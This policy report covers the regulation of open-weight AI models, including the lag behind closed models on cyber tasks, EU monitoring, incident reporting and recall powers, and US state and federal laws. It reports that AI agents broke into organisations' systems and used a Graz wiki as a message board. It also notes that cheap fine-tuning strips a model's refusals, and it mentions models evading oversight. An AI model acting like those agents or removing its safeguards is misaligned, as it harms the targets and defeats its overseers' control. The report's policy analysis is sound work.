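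The reference model may also turn out to be less safe than the developer thought, in which case the developer has six months to find another or carry out the parts of the assessment it skipped. A developer that hosts its model can restrict access in the meantime. If the weights have been published, it can't, and the skipped tests could only establish how serious the mistake was.

### How far open models trail closed ones

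Marginal risk depends partly on how close open models are to the best closed ones. British and American officials have measured this gap most carefully for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, matched each open-weight model with a closed model that performed similarly, then counted the months between their releases. The gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

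AISI gave the model 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, which ranged from beginner to expert level. It also tested the model on simulated networks, where it had to plan and carry out a whole attack. The most prominent network, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 computers. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

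GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai), was four months behind on the separate tasks and almost seven on the networks. AISI puts less weight on the network figure because it had fewer networks than tasks. AISI also made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar result with different tests. CAISI judged the model to be as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, and as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused any of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software with no stated criminal purpose.

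Kimi K3 followed a month after GLM-5.2 and was clearly better at cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. They concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once given initial access. A well-protected company would be a much harder target, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

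In a test of attacks on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses. The best closed models achieved it for about half of the flaws.

Epoch AI has used its own indexes to measure how far behind open-weight models are. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in hacking. Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability at four months since January 2026.

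| Source | Open-weight model | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
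| AISI, three new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026; weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months; 5 to the release of the weights |

The gap between open and closed models has stayed roughly the same since July, but both have become more capable. In spring 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. In July it was still unclear whether open models would follow. By November, anyone could download a model that performed as well on AISI's new networks as one of the best closed models of June.

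Defenders with access to the best closed models can use this gap to find and repair flaws. A large bank may do this in five months, but a small hospital may need longer to replace one old system.

Open models can also help defend against cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* mentions Antares, a family of open-weight models from Cisco that search code for flaws. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Both points are plausible. Tests of hacking ability do not settle the dispute because they measure how well a model attacks, not how quickly its victims can respond.

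### Whether each release raises the baseline

The main objection to marginal risk is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose ten developers publish models one after another, and each model scores four points higher on a virology test than the best open model before it. Four points is about the lead gpt-oss had over DeepSeek R1-0528 in the tests with SecureBio. Every developer can honestly report a small marginal risk, but the tenth model scores 40 points higher than the best open model available before the first release.

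Appendix 2 of the Code could allow something similar on a smaller scale. It permits minor increases over the reference model, and nothing in it seems to prevent a new model that has passed its own assessment from becoming the next reference. The developer must still judge each model's risks acceptable, which should eventually stop the process, but several models in a row could avoid independent testing before then.

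Developers can reply that withholding a model protects no one if a more capable one, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, is already available. A criminal could use the stronger model, so withholding the weaker one would deprive researchers and companies of it without making an attack any harder.

The reply is correct when the new model is worse in every way that matters to an attacker, but a lower score does not guarantee this. AISI estimated that a long attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far as the other two, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5. A criminal who targets thousands of badly protected companies might prefer the cheaper model. A weaker model could also add risk if it ran on an ordinary laptop.

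The existence of a stronger model can show that publishing a model's weights adds no risk only if the stronger model is also downloadable. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 helped show how capable gpt-oss was, but not that publishing it added no risk. OpenAI could monitor o3's users and switch the model off, but it can't do either with downloaded copies of gpt-oss.

The objection and the reply mostly concern different models. Withholding a model that is worse than the best open one usually achieves little. Publishing one that is even slightly better gives attackers something new and makes the next small step easier to justify. A developer with a better model should also compare it with a limit that stays fixed when competitors publish. OpenAI did this with its High level, and the Code's risk tiers can work the same way if developers do not keep raising them.

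Governments could also compare each new model with the best open model from a fixed earlier date, such as a year before. This would reveal the 40-point rise that ten separate comparisons did not show. It would help officials see how much more preparation hospitals and other likely targets need, though it would not make withholding the tenth model any more useful if the ninth was already public.

Whoever is about to publish the most capable open-weight model should therefore face the strictest testing before release. In 2026 that has usually been Zhipu or Moonshot AI. Neither has signed the Code, so for their models the AI Office has to rely on the Act's general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which doesn't include any of the chapter's detailed steps.

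## Monitoring, incident reports and recall after release

A signatory's duties under the Code continue after it publishes a model's weights. It must monitor how people use the model, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and act if the risks become unacceptable. A company that hosts its model can do much of this from its own records, but one that publishes the weights mostly depends on other people to report problems.

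### Monitoring downloaded copies

Measure 3.5 of the Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires "appropriate" monitoring of a model's abilities, behaviour and effects once it is on the market. It lists eleven methods that signatories must consider, though they need not use them all.

| Method in Measure 3.5 | Does it work for downloaded copies? |
|---|---|
| Watching code repositories, known malware, public forums and social media | Yes, for what people do in public |
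| Bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) | Yes |
| Supporting outside research | Yes |
| Community tests and public leaderboards | Yes |
| Regular talks with affected groups | Yes |
| User feedback, anonymous reporting channels and incident forms (three methods) | Only if users know about them and choose to take part |
| Collecting information on breaches of the terms of use | Partly, because the developer learns only of breaches that others discover |
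| Logging and analysing inputs and outputs | No, this needs a hosted service |
| Monitoring what outsiders cannot see, such as hidden reasoning | No, the Code's example covers only models that nobody can download |

A developer can learn quite a lot from public sources. People who share modified models on Hugging Face often name the original, and some advertise that they have removed its refusals. The developer can count these versions, download the most popular ones and test them. It may also find traces of its model in commercial products, as users did with Cursor's Composer 2. It will not find people this way if they have a reason to hide what they are doing.

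A signatory that also hosts its model must monitor its own service. Mistral can therefore learn how its customers use Large 4, but they are a biased sample of all users. A criminal who can run the weights privately has good reason to avoid a service that keeps logs. The logs are more useful for spotting accidents, which can happen to honest users wherever they run the model.

The Code also requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to a matching version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights gives evaluators access to the first version. A developer with an internal version that never refuses requests can let evaluators use it on the developer's premises instead of publishing it. Signatories normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

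The developer must update its Model Report if the findings undermine its reasons for accepting the risks. For its most capable models, it must also update the report every six months unless their abilities and behaviour have not changed. The Code lists further training, extra tools and more computation as ways in which a model's abilities can change, and it does not limit these to changes the developer makes. A developer that releases a model's weights and never changes them may therefore still owe the AI Office updates because other people have made the model more capable.

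### When monitoring ends

Under the Code's definition, monitoring lasts until the model is retired from the market. A model available only through its developer's service is retired on the day the developer switches it off. The retirement date is much less clear for a model whose weights other people have copied.

If a model counts as retired when its developer stops offering it, the developer could end its monitoring duty by deleting the download page, even while other companies sell access to the same weights. If a model counts as retired only when nobody offers it, a single mirror (a copy of the files on someone else's site) could extend the duty indefinitely. A small developer might then have to monitor a ten-year-old model that hardly anyone runs.

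The most sensible reading is probably that companies keep monitoring a model while they supply it commercially in the EU, with less effort as its use declines. The word "appropriate" allows this reading, but the AI Office should confirm it. Either way, deleting the model's page may not end the duty to report incidents, which covers "the entire model lifecycle".

### Serious-incident reports

The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Commitment 9 of the Code sets fixed deadlines for the initial report.

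| What the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or stolen weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Each deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, not from the incident itself. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Under the Code's recitals, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one.

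Developers must look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, rather than rely only on victims to report them. They must also tell the people who build on their models how to report problems.

Even when a company runs the model itself, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it reported an incident on time. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, OpenAI confirmed on 5 September 2026 that its AI agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report but would not say when. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it.

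### A crime committed with a private copy

Suppose a European signatory publishes the weights of a systemic-risk model. A criminal gang downloads them, spends $1,400 on fine-tuning to remove the refusals, and runs the modified model on its own computers. On 3 March it uses the model to break into a hospital's network and shut down the systems that store patient records.

At first, only the gang knows that a model was involved. The hospital can see that someone broke in, but an attack by a model may look much like one by a person. The developer sees nothing because the gang's requests never passed through its servers.

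On 10 June the police seize the gang's computers and find the model's files. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so an expert can probably identify the original by comparing the files with published models. The police tell the developer on 18 June.

Under the rules for models, only the developer must report the incident to the AI Office. The gang's fine-tuning is far below the one-third threshold for becoming a provider, and the gang would be unlikely to report itself anyway. The hospital may have to report the attack under cybersecurity law, but it need not find out which model the attackers used. The developer's report is due on 20 June, 109 days after the attack, if the disruption was irreversible, or on 23 June if the incident counts only as a cybersecurity breach. The developer has met its deadline in either case, but the gang had more than three months to attack other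 hospitals.

If the police never examine the files, or keep their findings secret until a trial, the developer may never have anything to report. AI can make it harder to link criminals to their crimes, according to a European Parliament study summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Privately run models make this harder still, because no company holds a record of who used them.

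#### What the report could contain

The initial report must give the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the available evidence of its involvement. It must also describe the developer's response and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. The developer could learn the dates and the harm from the hospital, and could name the original model. It could describe the chain of events only as far as the police were willing to share it.

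The developer would also have limited options. It could not close the gang's account or repair the copy, but it could warn other hospitals about the method of attack and reconsider its plans for the next release.

The final report must include an analysis of the cause, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. A company hosting the model could find the inputs and outputs in its logs, but in this case they exist only on the gang's disks, if the gang kept them. Under the Code, developers provide information "to the best of their knowledge" and can record what they do not have, so a report with large gaps can still comply.

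It is also unclear when this incident would count as resolved. The hospital may recover within weeks, but a gang member who escaped arrest could still have a copy of the model. Unless the AI Office accepts that an incident can be resolved while the means of repeating it still exist, the developer would have to send updates every four weeks indefinitely.

If the developer had not signed the Code, it would still have to report the attack without undue delay, but the Code's fixed deadlines would not bind it. If the model were below the top tier, the developer would have no duty to report the attack under the AI Act's model rules.

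A late and incomplete report can still improve later decisions. A serious incident involving a signatory's model or a similar one is a reason to update the Model Report. If the gang had used Kimi K3.1 Pro, a signatory with a similar model might have to reconsider its risk assessment, even though Moonshot AI has not signed the Code.

### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 91, as quoted on ai-act-law.eu, it can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance.

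If that is not enough, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do it. The office can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate its dangers, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for the same access that the provider's employees have, including to weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. Officials can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what they are testing. For an open-weight model, this power is most useful for examining what the developer has kept private.

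Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding. For instance, a developer could promise to offer a model only as a hosted service until it had finished further tests.

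A provider that ignores a request from the Commission can face a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of turnover or €15 million for intentional or negligent breaches, including misleading answers and refused access. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower figure for the last two. Unlike the rules on fines for nudification apps, Article 101 has no reduced ceiling for small companies. A start-up that gives away its weights and earns nothing could therefore be fined up to €15 million, though the amount must be proportionate.

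#### What recall means

The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* defines withdrawal as a measure "aiming to prevent" further supply of a system, and recall as one that aims to get the system returned, taken out of service or disabled.

If the words mean the same thing for models, a publisher could comply with a recall by making a serious attempt, even if many copies survived. This is the only workable reading for published weights, because the Commission could hardly call a developer negligent for failing to delete files from other people's computers.

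### Official pages, mirrors and private copies

The Commission can use these powers only against providers. How much they achieve depends on where a copy is.

| Power | Official download page | Mirror | Private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | The publisher must explain its tests and can supply download figures | The publisher can report only what it has noticed | The publisher usually knows nothing |
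| Evaluation | Officials can test the published version | The results also apply if the files are unchanged | Officials cannot test changes they have never seen |
| Restriction or withdrawal | The publisher can remove the files or block visitors from the EU | The publisher can ask the operator to remove them | No effect |
| Recall | The publisher can post a warning and ask users to delete their copies | The publisher can ask the operator to pass on the warning | Works only if the user hears of it and cooperates |
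| Fine | Gives the publisher a reason to act | Does not affect the operator, unless it is a provider | Does not affect the user, unless the user is a provider |

A mirror's operator may have duties under other laws, but the publisher often has no right to make it delete the files. The MIT licence lets anyone pass on the model and has no clause that ends this permission after a recall. A developer could add such a clause to its own licence. A smaller model might then lose its open-source exemption, but systemic-risk models don't qualify for that exemption anyway. The clause would give the developer a legal claim against companies that kept supplying a recalled model, though it would be little use against an anonymous uploader.

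The Commission can do the most before a model's weights are public. Under the July 2026 regulation, it can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, without opening full proceedings. Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after it began hosting the model, and a fast regulator could use a gap like that to stop a release. The regulation took effect on 10 August, too late for Kimi K3. To order interim measures, the Commission needs preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the AI Act, so a model's skill at hacking would not be enough, although a missing risk assessment might be.

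According to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, the Commission has to wait until the transition period for many older models ends in August 2027. By then, Llama 3.1 405B will have been downloadable for three years.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their safety duties.

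The European Commission asked some leading AI developers how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests to Euractiv.

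On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", Cornelißen reports. He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, which ran on models that OpenAI could switch off itself. His statement does not show how the Commission would recall a model that anyone can download.

The AI Office later sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. It did so because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

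#### Whether open publishers have faced action

At least one publisher of open-weight models has received a request: OpenAI, which publishes some, including gpt-oss. But the known questions to OpenAI concern models it ran itself. The Commission did not name the companies it contacted in August, and Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they were among them.

Other publishers of open models probably received the copyright questions. DeepSeek was an obvious candidate because in August the AI Accountability Lab could not find a training-data summary from the company, but there is no public confirmation that it received or answered a request.

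The Commission does not appear to have ordered changes to any model, open or closed, or fined any provider under these rules. In November, campaign groups and researchers were still urging EU leaders to ensure that the information requests led to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. Four months is not long for a new regulator, and the Commission normally has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. But a slow investigation of an open-weight model may end long after the weights have spread.

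#### The size of the team

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Uuk's October newsletter cites a New York Times count of about 40 people in the AI safety unit. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for that unit, and the campaign group Pour Demain wants at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as Christoph reports.

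A team of 40 can question a few dozen developers, but it cannot test every modified version of their models, so it will need tips from outside. The AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, and companies that build on a model can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) if they think the model's provider has broken the rules. The Dutch recruitment company could complain there if DeepSeek had failed to publish a training-data summary, but it could not report an anonymous stranger whose modified model broke no provider duty.

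### Whether recalling an open model is worthwhile

Many people think recalling an open model would have little effect, because a recall doesn't delete downloaded copies, and the people most determined to misuse the model have the strongest reason to keep theirs.

Supporters of recall can reply that a recall can reduce a model's use even if some copies remain. The developer would stop hosting the model and remove the official files. Banks, hospitals and software companies would mostly stop using it, because few legal departments would approve a model the Commission had recalled. The Commission could also press the developer to fix the problem before releasing another version in Europe.

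Losing hosted access would matter more for large models than for small ones. A trillion-parameter model needs expensive chips, so most users have to rent access. If the main services dropped it, casual abusers would find it much harder to use. A model that runs on a laptop would be almost as easy to use as before.

A recall's usefulness also depends on who is in danger. If a model working as an agent sometimes deletes its users' files or sends confidential records to strangers, the users are the victims, so they will want to hear about the fault and switch to something else. A recall would then work rather like one for a car with bad brakes, and most of the harm would stop even if thousands of old copies remained on people's disks.

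A recall does much less if the danger is that criminals will use the model to attack hospitals. The criminals will keep their copies, while a security company that used the same model to find flaws in hospital software will have to replace it. The Commission may do more good by warning hospitals quickly and asking the developer for tools that help them detect attacks. It should still consider stopping official downloads if the model is new and few people have it, since each day without an easy source keeps the model from some potential attackers.

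The Commission has the least influence over developers with little business in Europe. Mistral depends on the European market, so it has a strong reason to cooperate with a recall and to change its next model. A foreign start-up with no office or assets in the EU could ignore both the recall request and the fine, which the Commission would struggle to collect.

Developers could make recalls more effective by preparing for them before release. A developer could keep a list of the companies that host its model and offer a mailing list for safety warnings, which users could join without giving their names. This would cost very little, and it would let the developer reach many of the people who would stop using a dangerous model if they knew it was dangerous.

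## Disclosure, approval and registration rules in the United States and China

Outside the EU, governments have mostly chosen narrower tools. California, New York and Illinois make developers disclose how they manage severe risks. Congress is considering bills that would let the federal government block a model's release. China registers generative AI services offered to its public.

To see how each approach handles open weights, suppose a large American developer finishes training a model in spring 2028. The training took 2 × 10^26 operations and the company's revenue is well over $500 million, so the developer meets the compute and revenue tests in all three state laws. It plans to host the model for three weeks and then publish the weights.

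### Three state disclosure laws

California's SB 53 came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced most of the Act with California's wording. Illinois followed in July with a law that also requires outside audits, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

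The table compares the laws as they appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | From 1 January 2028 |
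| Transparency report | By the day of deployment | By the day of deployment | By the day of deployment |
| Incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Statement filed with the state | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

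All three laws address "catastrophic risk", which they all define as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

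#### What the developer must publish

A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that will pass the compute threshold, so the duty to have a safety framework can arise long before release. The framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, tests models against them, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. It must also cover how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model.

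The company chooses its own thresholds, as it would under the Seoul commitments or the EU's Code. But it must follow the framework it has published, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. For example, the law would require our developer to test each model by retraining it as an attacker would, before releasing the weights, only if the developer had promised that test in its framework.

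The transparency report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment. In it, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. The developer may publish the report and the weights at the same time, which would leave no time for objections before release.

#### When a hosted model becomes downloadable

None of the three laws exempts open weights or sets extra duties for them. California's comes closest to acknowledging open developers, by requiring the Department of Technology to consider the views of "the open-source community" before recommending new definitions.

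All three laws define "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Publishing weights therefore counts as deployment, and so does offering hosted access, because it makes the model available for use. This means our developer's transparency report is due when the three-week preview starts.

The developer does not seem to have to file another report when it publishes the weights. The duty applies to a new or substantially modified model, and customers would already have been using these same weights for three weeks. Yet publishing the weights means giving up control of the model. A developer that kept training its model during a preview, as Mistral did with Large 4, might owe a second report, but only because the model had changed. The states could close this gap by treating the publication of weights as a separate deployment.

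A developer might also argue that a research release is not a deployment, because the laws' definition of deployment excludes sharing a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it. This argument works for a model sent to a few testing laboratories, but it would be weak for files that anyone can download and build into a product.

#### Comparison with other models

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in a similar form elsewhere. This resembles the marginal-risk test, except that the other source cannot be a foundation model. A developer may therefore discount a recipe that its model repeats from a chemistry textbook, but not one whose only other source is another foundation model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

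Earlier open releases therefore do not raise the baseline for later ones. But the exclusion covers only information, so it matters more for weapons advice than for cyberattacks that a model carries out itself.

#### Incidents involving downloaded copies

The incident rules fit open models less well. The developer learned of the gang's attack on the hospital on 18 June. If the laws treated the attack as a "critical safety incident", the developer would have to report it by 21 June in New York and Illinois, and by 3 July in California.

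The developer probably would not have to report the attack. The attack did not injure 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage, and the gang was directing the model, so there was human supervision. The model also did not deceive its developer to escape monitoring, because the developer was not monitoring the gang's copy.

The laws also cover "unauthorized" modification of a model's weights that results in death or injury. This provision seems intended for theft or sabotage, but it could have the odd effect of making the duty to report depend on an open model's licence. The MIT licence lets anyone modify the model, so the gang's fine-tuning was authorised. If the licence had forbidden people to remove the safeguards and a patient had died, the developer might have had to report the same fine-tuning.

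Members of the public can also report incidents in all three states. This is useful for open models because a hospital or security researcher may learn of an incident months before the developer does. The states must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

#### Small publishers and modified models

A developer with revenue below $500 million does not need a safety framework, but it must still provide a basic transparency report, which covers details such as the model's languages and intended uses, and report critical incidents. The penalty clauses in all three laws name only large developers, so a start-up that publishes a frontier model and earns little from it faces no fine for ignoring these duties.

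The laws barely cover people who modify a model. A model counts as a frontier model if its original training and later fine-tuning together used more than 10^26 operations, but a developer appears to count as a frontier developer only if it used that much compute itself. Suppose one company publishes a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and a second company fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. The result is a frontier model, but neither company is clearly a frontier developer. The EU's one-third rule has a similar gap. Someone who spends $1,400 removing a model's refusals has no duties under any of these laws.

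#### Filing a statement with the state

New York and Illinois also effectively require large developers to register. From January 2027, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement, which gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. Developers must also pay a share of the regulator's costs.

For open models, this filing requirement could give officials a person to contact, which they lose under the EU's open-source exemption. A Chinese developer above both thresholds would have to file if it let New Yorkers download its weights, since that deploys the model there. Each state will publish a list of developers that have filed, so anyone could see which major publishers are missing.

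The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is less than 0.1% of revenue. The states can seek larger penalties for other breaches, but they would have trouble collecting any penalty from a company with no American assets.

#### What officials can learn before release

In *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* ("When 'Unreleased AI Models' Come into the Law's View"), a 2026 commentary on Huxiu, the Chinese lawyer Zhang Ying points out that American state laws have begun to cover training, although the core disclosures they require still start at deployment. Zhang thinks the real control over earlier stages comes from the duty to assess internal use and, in Illinois, from the annual audit.

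Every three months, large developers must normally send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. Companies often use a model internally before releasing it, so officials might hear about our developer's model while the developer still has the only copy. But these summaries cover dangers inside the company, such as a model evading oversight, not what outsiders could do with its weights. If a summary alarmed officials, they could ask questions or alert the federal government, but none of the three laws lets them stop the release.

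The Illinois audit is a better check on the decision to publish weights. The auditor must see unredacted documents, may have no financial interest in the developer and must describe any material departure from the law's requirements. An auditor could therefore discover that a company had published weights without doing the tests it had promised in its framework. But the audit is annual, so the discovery might come many months after the release.

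### California's vetoed SB 1047

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have regulated what developers did as well as what they disclosed. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training, developers would have had to secure the model against theft, write a safety protocol and build the ability to shut the model down.

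The bill required the developer to assess, before release, whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The bill therefore allowed open releases in principle but could have prohibited a particular one.

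#### How far the shutdown duty reached

The shutdown duty alarmed open-source developers more than almost anything else in the bill. It provoked a debate about the effect on open-source development (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). Early drafts referred to stopping all copies and derivatives of a model, without clearly limiting this to the developer's own computers. If the duty extended to copies on other people's computers, it would have made publishing weights illegal, because publishers cannot shut those copies down.

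Lawmakers narrowed the shutdown duty so that, in the final bill, a "full shutdown" covered training, the model and its derivatives only where the developer controlled them. A developer that published its model's weights would have needed a way to switch off its own hosted version, but not the copies on other people's machines.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, still objected in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might later shut down. The final wording resolves most of this concern for anyone who runs a downloaded copy. It doesn't help companies that rely on the developer's hosted service, but they face the same risk with any supplier.

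The amendment also shows why a shutdown duty achieves so little for open models. A duty that covers only the developer's copies does nothing about the ones that are hardest to control, and extending it to every copy amounts to a ban on publishing the model.

#### Who answered for modified copies

SB 1047 had a clearer rule for modified models than the state laws that followed it. If someone fine-tuned a copy of a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, the copy became a new covered model and that person became its developer. Any other modified copy remained a "derivative" of the original.

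At the chip prices used earlier, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $42 million, so very few modifiers would have crossed California's threshold. For a model that took 10^26 operations to train, that threshold is close to the EU's, which is one-third of the original model's training compute. The gap widens for larger models because California's threshold was fixed. Our developer's model took 2 × 10^26 operations, so a modifier would cross the EU's threshold at about 6.7 × 10^25, more than twice California's.

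The rules also differ in how they treat models below the threshold. SB 1047 would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause or enable critical harm. The $1,400 version without refusals would have been a derivative, so the developer would have had to consider before release how easily someone could make it.

The more serious objection from open-source developers was that a publisher would be responsible for the work of people it didn't know. Meta, which opposed the bill, and others warned that developers would stop releasing their best models rather than accept that risk.

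Supporters, including State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety. A developer that had tested its model seriously would have had a good defence even if someone misused it, and the bill applied only to extremely expensive models and extremely serious harm. Supporters could also point out that California courts can already hold companies liable for negligence.

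The bill's supporters and opponents were both partly right. Reasonable care is a familiar legal standard, but nobody knew what it required of a publisher whose safeguards could be quickly removed. In 2024 there was no established way to test a model after retraining it as an attacker might. OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss a year later, giving courts and developers an example to compare other tests with, so a similar bill would be easier to apply today. If such tests had shown that a model was still dangerous, reasonable care might have meant keeping its weights private, as the bill's supporters intended.

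Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He then appointed a group of experts, whose recommendations led to SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the new bill "much narrower" and "very light-touch". SB 53 dropped the shutdown duty, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the duty of care for derivatives, but it still uses the size of the training run to decide which developers it covers.

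### Federal bills that could stop a release

In late 2026, members of Congress proposed going back to direct control. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three such bills, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who would test the model | Power over its release | Other main features |
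|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government could block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer would need approval before release | A full licensing system for advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous model | Safety standards, developer liability and limits on the pace of development |

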